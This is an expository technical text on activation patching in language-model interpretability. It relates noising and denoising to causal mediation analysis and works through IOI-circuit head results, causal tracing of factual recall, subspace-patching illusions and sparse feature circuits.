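Epidemiologists studied these quantities long before anyone patched a language model. They ask how an exposure, such as a drug, affects an outcome, and how much of the effect passes through a mediator, which is an intermediate variable that the exposure changes. The part that passes through the mediator is the indirect effect and the rest is the direct effect. (In work on transformers, "direct effect" often refers instead to a component's own route to the logits.)

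Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that the usual method of estimating direct effects, adjusting for the mediator, can be biased. They also showed that a trial that randomises only the exposure can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even if each patient receives both treatments in turn.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives a general definition of the indirect effect. In one example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin affects the disease. To find the drug's direct effect, a researcher can compare treatment with no treatment while holding aspirin fixed. But no variable can be held fixed to leave only the effect through aspirin. Pearl instead imagines withholding the drug and giving each patient the amount of aspirin they would have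 taken if treated. Any change in the patient's condition is then due to the aspirin the drug would have caused them to take.

This is the same procedure as denoising. The drug corresponds to the clean prompt and the aspirin to the component's activation. The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt but gives the component its activation from the clean prompt.

In medicine this is usually a thought experiment, because nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if treated. An experimenter can run a language model on both prompts repeatedly and get the same activations each time. They can therefore measure all four outputs without the statistical assumptions that medical studies need.

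Pearl also proved that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In a linear system, this is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. In patching, the gap equals the denoising effect plus Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), the loss from corrupting the bypass while the component stays clean.

VanderWeele (2013) later treated the interaction as a separate quantity in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*. He showed that what researchers often take as the indirect effect consists of a "pure" indirect effect, which corresponds to the denoising effect, and a mediated interaction, which corresponds to the interaction term. Together with the bypass effect, these make up the whole gap.

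VanderWeele (2014), in *A unification of mediation and interaction*, then divided the total effect into four parts. This division also needs a fixed reference level for the mediator, such as no aspirin. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* explains that one of the four parts disappears if the reference level is the value the mediator takes without the exposure. In patching, that value is the component's corrupted activation, so three parts are enough. The fourth would matter if an experimenter also compared both activations with a third value, such as zero.

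### Mediation analysis in language models

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this framework to language models to study gender bias. They measured bias by dividing the probability of "he" as the next word by the probability of "she". For the prompt "The nurse said that", this ratio is 3.1% / 22.4%, or about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", it rose to 31.5% / 2.4%, or about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

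Following Pearl's definitions, Vig and colleagues measured indirect and direct effects with a single neuron as the mediator. For the indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". For the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but kept the neuron at its "nurse" value. If "The man said that" is the clean prompt, the indirect effect is a denoising effect and the direct effect is a bypass effect.

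They applied the same analysis to attention heads, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The two possible continuations were "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. They replaced "she" with "he" in the altered version and patched a head's attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words. For the ten heads in GPT-2 small with the largest indirect effects, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect.

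Vig and colleagues found this surprising, since nothing guarantees it in such a non-linear model. They worked out when the sum is exact, which in patching terms is when the noising and denoising effects are equal. Their finding therefore means that these heads had small interaction terms on these prompts.

### One name for two quantities

The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings. Pearl and Vig et al. use it for the effect measured against the reference background, which is the denoising effect. Many epidemiologists use it for the sum of the pure indirect effect and the mediated interaction, which is the noising effect. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* uses it in this second sense. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by using the names "pure natural indirect effect" and "total natural indirect effect".

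In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) apply the epidemiologists' usage to activation patching. They call the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect. They acknowledge that this differs from Pearl's usage and say they chose it because noising is more common in practice. Vig and colleagues therefore use "natural indirect effect" for the opposite patch.

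The word "pure" also implies that the denoising effect is the more basic of the two. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the denoising effect as the part that flows only through the component, and the noising effect as that part plus a hidden interaction. The algebra supports starting from the noising effect just as well, and describing the denoising effect as the noising effect minus the interaction.

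The same point follows from Pearl's theorem. Apart from its sign, the noising effect is the natural indirect effect of going from the clean prompt to the corrupted one. It looks contaminated only if the corrupted run is the reference, and there is no reason to prefer that reference when studying how the model produces its normal behaviour on the clean prompt.

### The interaction as curvature

The size of the interaction depends on how much the component's output changes between the prompts, how much the bypass changes, and how strongly the later computation curves. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this for transformers.

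Let δ_M be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and δ_B the difference between the clean and corrupted bypass. Both are vectors in the residual stream. The stream's values in the four runs are the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. All the later layers together compute the metric as a function of the stream.

Now imagine moving gradually across the parallelogram. A number s goes from 0 to 1 as the component changes from corrupted to clean, and a number t does the same for the bypass. The denoising effect is the total change in the metric as s goes from 0 to 1 with t held at 0. The noising effect is the same change with t held at 1. They differ only if the slope of the metric in the s direction changes as t increases. Adding up that change over the whole parallelogram gives

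interaction term = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the average of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the residual stream. Second derivatives measure how slopes change, so they measure curvature. It follows that

|interaction term| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (maximum curvature in the parallelogram)

where ‖δ_M‖ and ‖δ_B‖ are the lengths of the two vectors.

The interaction is zero whenever the effect of changing the component and the bypass together equals the sum of the effects of changing each alone. This happens if either one is the same in both prompts. It also happens, however much the prompts differ, if the later computation is affine, meaning that its output is a fixed weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

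The formula requires a smooth function. The usual parts of a transformer (softmax, normalisation and the common activation functions GELU and SiLU) are smooth. The capped sum has a sharp corner, so the formula doesn't apply to it, but the definition in terms of four outputs does.

The logistic neuron from the discussion of saturation can produce every kind of interaction, depending on its constant input, which was originally −3. Its two inputs are now the component and the bypass, and each adds 6 when clean and 0 when corrupted.

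| Constant input | Both corrupted | One clean | Both clean | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.91 | +0.86 |
| −6 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.05 | −0.86 |

The neuron behaves much like an AND gate when the constant is −9 and much like an OR gate when it is −3. When the constant is −6, the function is far from affine, but the interaction is exactly zero because upward curvature in one half of the range cancels downward curvature in the other. Equal effects in both directions are therefore weak evidence that the later computation is simple.

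Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the prediction on six heads of the IOI circuit by moving each head's patched activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. It was negative for head 9.9, a Name Mover, and positive for head 8.6, an S-Inhibition head.

### How often the rankings disagree

Researchers often use patching to rank components, so it matters whether both directions give the same ranking. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every attention head on five sets of prompts, averaged them over the prompts and calculated the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The results for GPT-2 small were as follows.

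| Task | Difference between clean and corrupted prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, swapped names | the names exchange roles | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | a word changes the gender | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | the last two digits of a year become 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI, ABC names | unrelated names replace the original ones | 0.509 |

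In the greater-than task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose an ending above 32. Agreement was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for IOI with ABC names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the similarity of the prompts. Similar prompts change the component and the bypass only slightly, which limits the interaction. They give the same explanation for the additivity that Vig and colleagues found when changing only a pronoun.

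This can't be the whole explanation if similarity means similar wording. The greater-than prompts differ only in two digits, yet the correlation is barely higher than with three unrelated names. The formula depends on distances between activations and on curvature, and a small change in the text can have a large effect on both.

Symmetry in the prompt set may also contribute. In a balanced set such as TransformerLens's eight IOI prompts, each pair also appears in reverse, with the answers swapped. Noising a head in one pair is the same experiment as denoising it in the reversed pair, so the average noising and denoising effects must be equal for every head. The interaction averages to zero even if it is large on each pair. Swapped names and singular–plural pairs are easy to balance this way, whereas a change to ABC names or to the year 01 goes in only one direction. A high correlation between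 noising and denoising effects on a balanced set may therefore be weak evidence that they agree on individual prompts.

The low correlations also need caution because Spearman's statistic weights all ranks equally. In GPT-2 small on IOI with ABC names, the 92 heads (of 144) ranked from 32nd to 123rd by denoising all have average effects between −0.008 and 0.006. Their order hardly matters to anyone looking for the circuit, but it affects the correlation, so the value of 0.509 doesn't show how much the two directions disagree about the important heads.

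### Compiled transformers

Interactions are mostly absent from Tracr models, which researchers use to test their methods. Tracr converts a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench collection. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the component changed the output.

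Tracr gives each variable of the program its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component can therefore interact with its bypass only if a later operation combines the component's output with something else that differs between the inputs, for example by comparing two counts. Trained networks don't separate variables this way, so a method that uses only one direction of patching may find every component in a compiled model and still miss many in a trained one.

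### The IOI heads one at a time

Each direction misses some heads in the IOI circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects over 1,000 pairs of clean and ABC prompts and ranked all 144 heads from most helpful to most harmful. The table lists twelve of the circuit's 26 heads, with ranks in brackets.

| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
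| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name Mover | 0.821 (3) | 0.378 (10) | −0.443 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 8.10 | S-Inhibition | 0.254 (7) | 0.960 (4) | +0.706 |
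| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | +0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
| 11.10 | Negative Name Mover | −0.849 (143) | −0.828 (143) | +0.021 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Noising ranks the Name Movers too low. Restoring head 9.9 in an ABC run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head, but corrupting it in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Corrupting head 9.6 actually raises the logit difference by 0.473, so an experimenter who used only noising would conclude that this head, one of the three that copy the answer, is harmful. Ranking heads by the absolute size of the effect would put 9.6 in ninth place, high enough to draw attention.

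Noising also underrates heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10, the four Backup Name Movers that behave most like the main Name Movers. They rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising.

These results are surprising for heads that write directly to the logits. Head 9.9 adds the same vector to the residual stream in both experiments, and if the model only summed these vectors, the two effects would be equal. The difference of 2.281 must arise after layer 9's attention heads write to the stream, either in later components or in the final normalisation. So even for heads near the output, adding contributions in the residual stream protects less against missed causes than it seems to.

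Denoising misses most of the heads at the start of the circuit. Noising places all nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads among the top 26, while denoising places only head 5.5 there, in 19th place with an effect of 0.020. S-Inhibition heads also do much better under noising, although three of the four still rank in the top ten by denoising.

As Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, an ABC prompt has no repeated name for the detection mechanism to find. The choice of metric adds to the difficulty. Restoring an early head supplies the signal that a name is repeated, but that signal can only direct the Name Movers to copy a name from the prompt, which doesn't contain "Mary". Restoring a clean Name Mover output works immediately because the output already contains "Mary".

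The swapped-name prompt contains "Mary", and noising and denoising give nearly the same ranking of heads. But both versions of that prompt repeat a name, and noising leaves all four Induction heads out of the top 26. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second with ABC names. Agreement between the two directions therefore doesn't show that either has found the whole circuit.

The Negative Name Movers have negative effects in both directions, so a positive interaction means that these heads do less harm in the clean run than in the corrupted one.

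All these figures are averages, and the effects vary widely from pair to pair. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs is larger than the average effect. For head 10.0, it is about 1.05, compared with an average of 0.821. The 95% margins of error are small because there are 1,000 pairs, and a ranking based on only a few prompts could be quite different.

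### Whether to remove or report the interaction

Removing the interaction as an error would mean ranking heads by their denoising effects, which would leave out eight of the nine early heads that the IOI circuit needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore argue for reporting the interaction as a result. A large interaction indicates that a component's importance depends on what the rest of the model is doing, and that a ranking in one direction might wrongly discard it.

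They take this position from epidemiology. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that mediated interaction reflects a real process, though statisticians often treat it as a nuisance. For example, acid reflux can inflame the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues, which makes this an interaction between reflux and inflammation. Radiation damage to the gonads, by contrast, is permanent and causes infertility even after the exposure ends, so the effect of the radiation is purely indirect.

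Their most complete case of interaction involves clownfish, which are all born male. One male in a group becomes female and then needs another male to produce offspring. The group of males is the exposure and the female is the mediator. Neither the males alone nor the female alone can produce offspring, so the whole effect is interaction, as in the product example, and an analysis that dismissed interaction as a nuisance could not explain how clownfish reproduce.

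The analogy supports measuring the interaction. This takes little compute, since the 144 heads of GPT-2 small need 288 patched runs per prompt pair instead of 144, but interpreting the result is harder.

The sign of the interaction alone doesn't identify a component's role. Induction heads help the model and Negative Name Movers harm it, but both have positive interactions. The sign of the denoising effect separates these two groups, but heads within a group can still differ. Of the eight Backup Name Movers, five have the negative interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues associate with backup behaviour, head 9.7 has a clearly positive one (+0.181), and the other two have interactions close to zero.

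The IOI circuit is also an unusually favourable test. Wang and colleagues had already worked out what its heads do, partly by disabling whole groups of them, so the interactions could be compared with known roles. The heads fall into fairly distinct groups, too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that interactions would be hard to interpret in a model whose functions are spread more diffusely across components.

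A component's interaction term also doesn't show which other components are responsible, because it treats everything in the bypass as a single unit that is either clean or corrupted. The value of −2.281 for head 9.9 could reflect an interaction with one other head or with dozens, and finding out which requires patching those heads together with 9.9.

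## Choosing where to patch

The noising and denoising effects of the IOI heads came from patching each head's whole output. An experimenter can also patch something larger, such as the residual stream at one position, or something smaller, such as a head's query. The site determines both what the patch replaces and what stays in the bypass.

| Site | What the patch replaces | What remains in the bypass | What the result can distinguish |
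|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer, all positions | everything the later layers read | nothing | nothing |
| Residual stream, one layer, one position | the sum of all outputs so far at that position | the stream at every other position | where the information is at that depth |
| Attention or MLP output of one layer | what that layer adds | the stream entering the layer | which layer contributes |
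| Output of one head | what that head adds | the stream and the layer's other heads | which head contributes |
| Attention pattern of one head | the weights on each position | also the head's values | whether it matters where the head looks |
| Query or key of one head | one of the two inputs to the attention scores | also the other input and the values | which input directs the head |
| Value of one head | the content available for copying | also the attention pattern | whether it matters what the head copies |
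| One direction or feature | part of an activation | also the rest of that activation | which part of the activation matters |

### The residual stream

Each layer reads only the residual stream that the previous layers have produced. Patching the stream at all positions after some layer therefore gives the later layers the same input they had in the source run, and the model produces the same output. This happens at every layer of every model, so this patch is useful only for checking the code.

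Patching one position at one layer is more informative. The clean and swapped-name IOI prompts differ only at position S2, the one name in the second sentence. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so activations before S2 are the same in both runs, and patching them does nothing. Patching S2 at the embedding turns one prompt into the other. After the last layer, only the stream at END, the final "to", affects the prediction, so information about the name has to move from S2 to END in between. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe, the S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 move it. Restoring S2 after those layers is too late, because the heads have already read the stream there.

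Patching the residual stream at every layer and position shows where the information is at each layer. It doesn't show which component put it there, because the stream is a sum of many components' outputs.

### Layer outputs and single heads

Patching the output of an attention or MLP layer replaces only one term of that sum. A large effect shows that the layer's contribution differs between the prompts in a way that affects the model's output, but the layer may mostly be passing on what earlier layers computed.

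To patch a single attention head, the experimenter can replace either the head's weighted average of values, before the output matrix multiplies it, or the resulting vector afterwards. Patching the whole head has the same effect at either site because the output matrix is fixed. The weighted average is smaller, with 64 numbers per position in GPT-2 small instead of 768. The two sites are not interchangeable when the experimenter patches only some directions within the activation.

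The experimenter must also decide which positions to include. Zhang and Nanda patched each head's output at all positions when searching for the IOI circuit. They altered S2, restored heads one at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Using swapped names as the corruption and logit difference as the metric, they found three of the four S-Inhibition heads and both Negative Name Movers. They found only one of the three Name Movers, one of the two Induction heads and neither of the two Duplicate Token heads, not counting heads labelled "fuzzy". They concluded that finding the whole circuit had also required path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

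Wessel patched each group of heads only at the positions where it was thought to act. He patched the heads that abstract the rule from the examples at the third token of each example, and the other two groups at the final position. Restricting the positions supports a more specific claim about what a head does, but the experimenter needs a hypothesis first and will miss anything the head does elsewhere.

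### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head's output depends on its attention pattern, which sets how much weight each position gets, and on the value vectors at those positions. Patching either one leaves the other unchanged.

With swapped names, the first clause is "John and Mary went to the store" in both prompts, so a Name Mover at END has the same values at these two names in both runs. Its output differs because it attends to "Mary" in the clean run and to "John" in the corrupted one. Restoring the clean attention pattern should therefore recover nearly all of the head's effect, whereas restoring the values at the two names can't change anything.

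With ABC names, the first clause is "Alice and Bob went to the store". Restoring the clean pattern makes the head attend to the second name, which is now "Bob", so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" should barely move. Restoring the clean values makes "John" and "Mary" available for copying, but the corrupted pattern should not favour "Mary". The head needs both its clean pattern and its clean values to write "Mary" strongly. Patching the head's whole output restores both at once, so it can't show that each is needed.

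Patching queries and keys separately shows what determines the pattern. For a reading position i and an earlier position j,

attention score = (query at i) · (key at j) / constant

Patching the query at position i can change the attention scores for all the positions that i attends to. Patching the key at position j changes how well j matches the queries at later positions, so it can change how much each of them attends to j.

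Changing one head's values can change where a later head attends. Zhang and Nanda restored the values of the S-Inhibition heads in a corrupted run. When the prompt had been corrupted by swapping names, the normalised score was 1.04, a full recovery, because the restored signal fed into the Name Movers' queries and their attention nearly returned to its clean pattern. When the prompt had been corrupted with Gaussian noise, the score was only 0.49.

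### Queries and keys as an AND gate

Suppose a query q and a key k are single numbers, and the attention score is their product. In the clean run, q = 2 and k = 3, and in the corrupted run, both are 1.

| Query | Key | Score |
|---|---|---|
| clean (2) | clean (3) | 6 |
| corrupted (1) | clean (3) | 3 |
| clean (2) | corrupted (1) | 2 |
| corrupted (1) | corrupted (1) | 1 |

Restoring q in the corrupted run raises the score by 1, from 1 to 2. Corrupting q in the clean run lowers it by 3, from 6 to 3. The gap of 2 between these effects is the interaction term, which equals the change in q times the change in k, (2 − 1) × (3 − 1). The gap is also 2 for k, since restoring k raises the score by 2 and corrupting it lowers the score by 4. Queries and keys therefore behave like an AND gate. Part of the clean score appears only when both are clean, so an experimenter who only denoises queries will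 underestimate how much the clean score depends on them.

In a real head, the interaction in the score is the dot product of the two changes, divided by the same constant as the score. It is zero if the changes are perpendicular and negative if they point in opposing directions, so not every head behaves like an AND gate.

The softmax can also reverse the result. Suppose the head can attend to one other position, whose score stays fixed. The table gives the attention weight on the original position.

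| Other position's score | Both corrupted | Only q clean | Only k clean | Both clean | Denoising effect of q | Noising effect of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

When the competing score is 3, noising the query has three times the effect of denoising it, as in the raw scores. When the competing score is 0, a clean key is enough to make the head attend almost entirely to the original position, so corrupting the query makes little difference. The raw scores are the same in both rows, but the head behaves more like an OR gate in the second. So experimenters should patch queries and keys in both directions even when they know how the score is computed.

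This is more complicated in many recent models, where several query heads share the same keys and values. In the models Wessel studied, Gemma 2-2B has 8 query heads but only 4 sets of keys and values, while Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B each have 32 query heads and 8 sets. Patching one shared key therefore changes the attention of two heads in Gemma and four in the others, so the effect can't be attributed to a single head. Wessel avoided this problem by patching each query head's output just before the output matrix, where every head has its own activation.

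TransformerLens, which Wessel used, also gives each query head its own copy of the shared key and value matrices, so an experimenter can patch the key for one head alone. But that patch puts the model in a state it could never reach without intervention, because heads from the same group read different keys at the same position. It can show what one head uses the key for, while a patch on the shared key shows what the model would do if the key changed for every head in the group.

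### Causal tracing of factual recall

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made the best-known comparison of sites before most of this advice existed. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they studied where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, recalls facts, using 1,000 prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the prompt's subject, such as "The Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings. This lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. The paper then restored clean activations at one site at a time and let the rest of the network recompute.

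In "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", restoring a single layer's attention or MLP output had almost no effect, so the outputs of ten consecutive layers were restored together. For the residual stream, which the paper calls the hidden state, restoring a single layer was enough.

| What they restored | Position | Peak average gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
| residual stream at one layer (layer 15) | last subject token | 8.7 points |
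| ten MLP outputs (around layer 17) | last subject token | 6.6 points |
| ten attention outputs | last subject token | 1.6 points |
| ten attention outputs (around layer 32) | last prompt token | about 8 points |

(An appendix puts the restored probability for the first row at 15.0%, which would make the gain about 6.5 points.)

The effect at the last prompt token is expected, because the model makes its prediction there. The new finding was the earlier site, at the subject's last token in the middle layers, where MLP outputs had about four times the effect of attention outputs. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers look up facts about the subject and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

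A further experiment restored the residual stream at the subject token but froze the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, while restoring higher layers still worked. Freezing attention outputs produced no such change. This is better evidence for the MLPs' role than the window results are, because it shows that clean information about the subject does little unless the MLPs can process it.

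The last subject token isn't always the decisive one to restore. The decisive word was "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric", where restoring "Electric" didn't matter, and "Windows" in "Windows Media Player".

The balance between attention and MLPs also varies with the model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) applied the method to GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and found that attention had a strong effect in the earliest layers at the last subject token. It suggests that attention is assembling the subject's name from its separate tokens. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same two sites as in GPT-2 XL in four models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, with MLPs dominating the early site and attention the late one. Like the original method, it used noise and windows of layers, so it has the same weaknesses.

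### Changing the corruption and the window

Meng and colleagues checked that their results held with other kinds of noise and when they corrupted an extra token after the subject, but they didn't replace the noise with a matched prompt. Zhang and Nanda did this with 145 pairs of factual prompts, swapping the subject, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

Zhang and Nanda restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, but the peak was much weaker with exchanged subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with exchanged subjects, whichever metric they used. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, exchanging tokens gave the sharper result. The height of the peak therefore depends on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt, though Zhang and Nanda don't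 claim that the peak under noise is an illusion.

The metric affects which position looks important. Zhang and Nanda divided the summed effects at the last subject token by those at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| exchanged subjects | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and logit difference, the last subject token had less effect than the middle ones. The MLPs may still recall facts at the last subject token, but how concentrated the effect is there depends heavily on the metric.

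Zhang and Nanda also compared patching a window of layers together with patching each layer separately and adding the effects. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original study, the peak from patching together was 1.40 times the peak from adding for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

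They suggest that patching a window might stop corrupted information from passing through the layers in between, or that several layers might do together what none can do alone. They speculate that the gap comes from non-linear effects, but a linear network can produce one too. Suppose restoring the first of two MLPs adds d₁ to the output, restoring the second adds d₂, and the second MLP responds to any change in the first by adding *a* times that change.

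separate patches, added together = d₁ + a·d₁ + d₂

both patched together = d₁ + d₂

Patching both MLPs overwrites the second one's response, so the term a·d₁ disappears. If a is positive, adding the separate effects counts some of the benefit twice, and the window looks smaller. If a is negative, the second MLP partly cancels the first, and the window looks larger. The ratios above 1 could therefore come from non-linear effects, later MLPs offsetting earlier ones, or both.

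If the effect peaks when a ten-layer window is patched, that supports a claim about the ten layers together, not about the layer at the window's centre. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

### Patching one direction

Models may store a piece of information as a direction in an activation, spread across many neurons, so researchers also patch single directions. If a is the source activation, b the destination activation and v a direction of length 1, then

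patched activation = b + (v · a − v · b) v

This gives b the same value as a along v and leaves b unchanged in every perpendicular direction. Researchers often find v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output as intended.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a search can find a direction the model doesn't normally use. Its smallest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0. The output is therefore always x, and it comes entirely from the third number.

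An input of 1 gives hidden numbers (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the third number from the run on 5 into the run on 1 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two numbers gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch turns the difference in the first number into a nonzero second number, although neither number contributes to the output in a normal run. The second number resembles the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues describe.

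The hidden activations of an MLP layer have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal that carries the repeated name's position, first or second, to the Name Movers. They patched between prompts with the two names in opposite order in the first clause, so a successful patch should make GPT-2 small predict the repeated name. They compared the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, which has no known role in the circuit, with the residual stream after layer 8. Removing more than 100% of the logit difference means that the repeated name has the higher logit on average.

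| Patch at the final position | Logit difference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

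The disconnected part of a direction is the part that doesn't affect later components. Removing it eliminates most of the effect of patching the direction in the MLP, but little of the effect in the residual stream. Patching the MLP direction also has a much larger effect than patching the whole MLP activation, which contains it. This difference is a useful warning sign, although it could also arise if the MLP really carried the signal along two directions that cancelled out.

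In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern for 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could change the fact the model recalled, while patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. They also proved that for any such patch, a small edit to the MLP's weights has the same effect. This may explain why editing a layer can change a fact that the layer doesn't seem to store.

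Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as discoveries about representations spread across many neurons. They also argue that the test fails on the toy network, because removing the disconnected part from the direction that carries the signal leaves only 20% of its effect, and the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5.

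That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues patch the whole line along which the vector lies, which means rescaling it to length 1. The output is then 5 again, but it is also 5 when the illusory direction is tested this way. The network outputs a single number, so every direction that affects the output has the same remainder after rescaling. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works.

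Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The model solves the task 91.6% of the time, and they see a direction that flips 4.2% of its predictions as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components of a circuit usually contribute to the same signal, so a direction that removes nearly half the logit difference is significant even if it rarely flips the answer alone. For the factual prompts, Wu and colleagues point out that DAS trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Training could simply find a direction that produces the other answer, and that direction probably wouldn't work for any other fact.

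The disagreement is mainly about what counts as an explanation, and the practical advice is compatible. Experimenters should train a direction on many examples and test it on new ones. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because all information reaching the later layers passes through it. They further recommend checking that known components write to the direction and read from it.

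### Patching sparse autoencoder features

Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder to divide an activation into features plus an error term for whatever the features miss. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) treats each feature and each error term as a separate patching site.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" compares sparse autoencoder features with neurons on subject-verb agreement, for example choosing between "is" and "are". About 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the behaviour in the small model Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma-2-2B. Accounting for half of the behaviour with neurons took about 1,500 in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. The comparison favours the features, because a single error term can contain a whole vector of activation that the features don't explain. Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted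 both models.

With so many sites, patching each one separately would take too long. Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients:

estimated effect = (slope of the metric at the clean activation) · (change in the activation)

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every site at once. It assumes the metric changes linearly, so it can miss a site whose effect is saturated in the clean run. Marks and colleagues found it accurate except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where it underestimated effects. For their main results, they averaged the slope over ten points between the two activations.

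### Working from coarse to fine

A search can start with the sites that need the least prior knowledge and use each result to choose the next.

1. Patch the residual stream at each layer and position to find where the relevant information is and when it moves.
2. Patch attention and MLP outputs at those layers and positions, one layer at a time, and try windows if single layers do little.
3. Patch the individual heads in layers where attention matters.
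4. For the important heads, patch the pattern and the values separately. If the pattern matters, patch the queries and keys in both directions.
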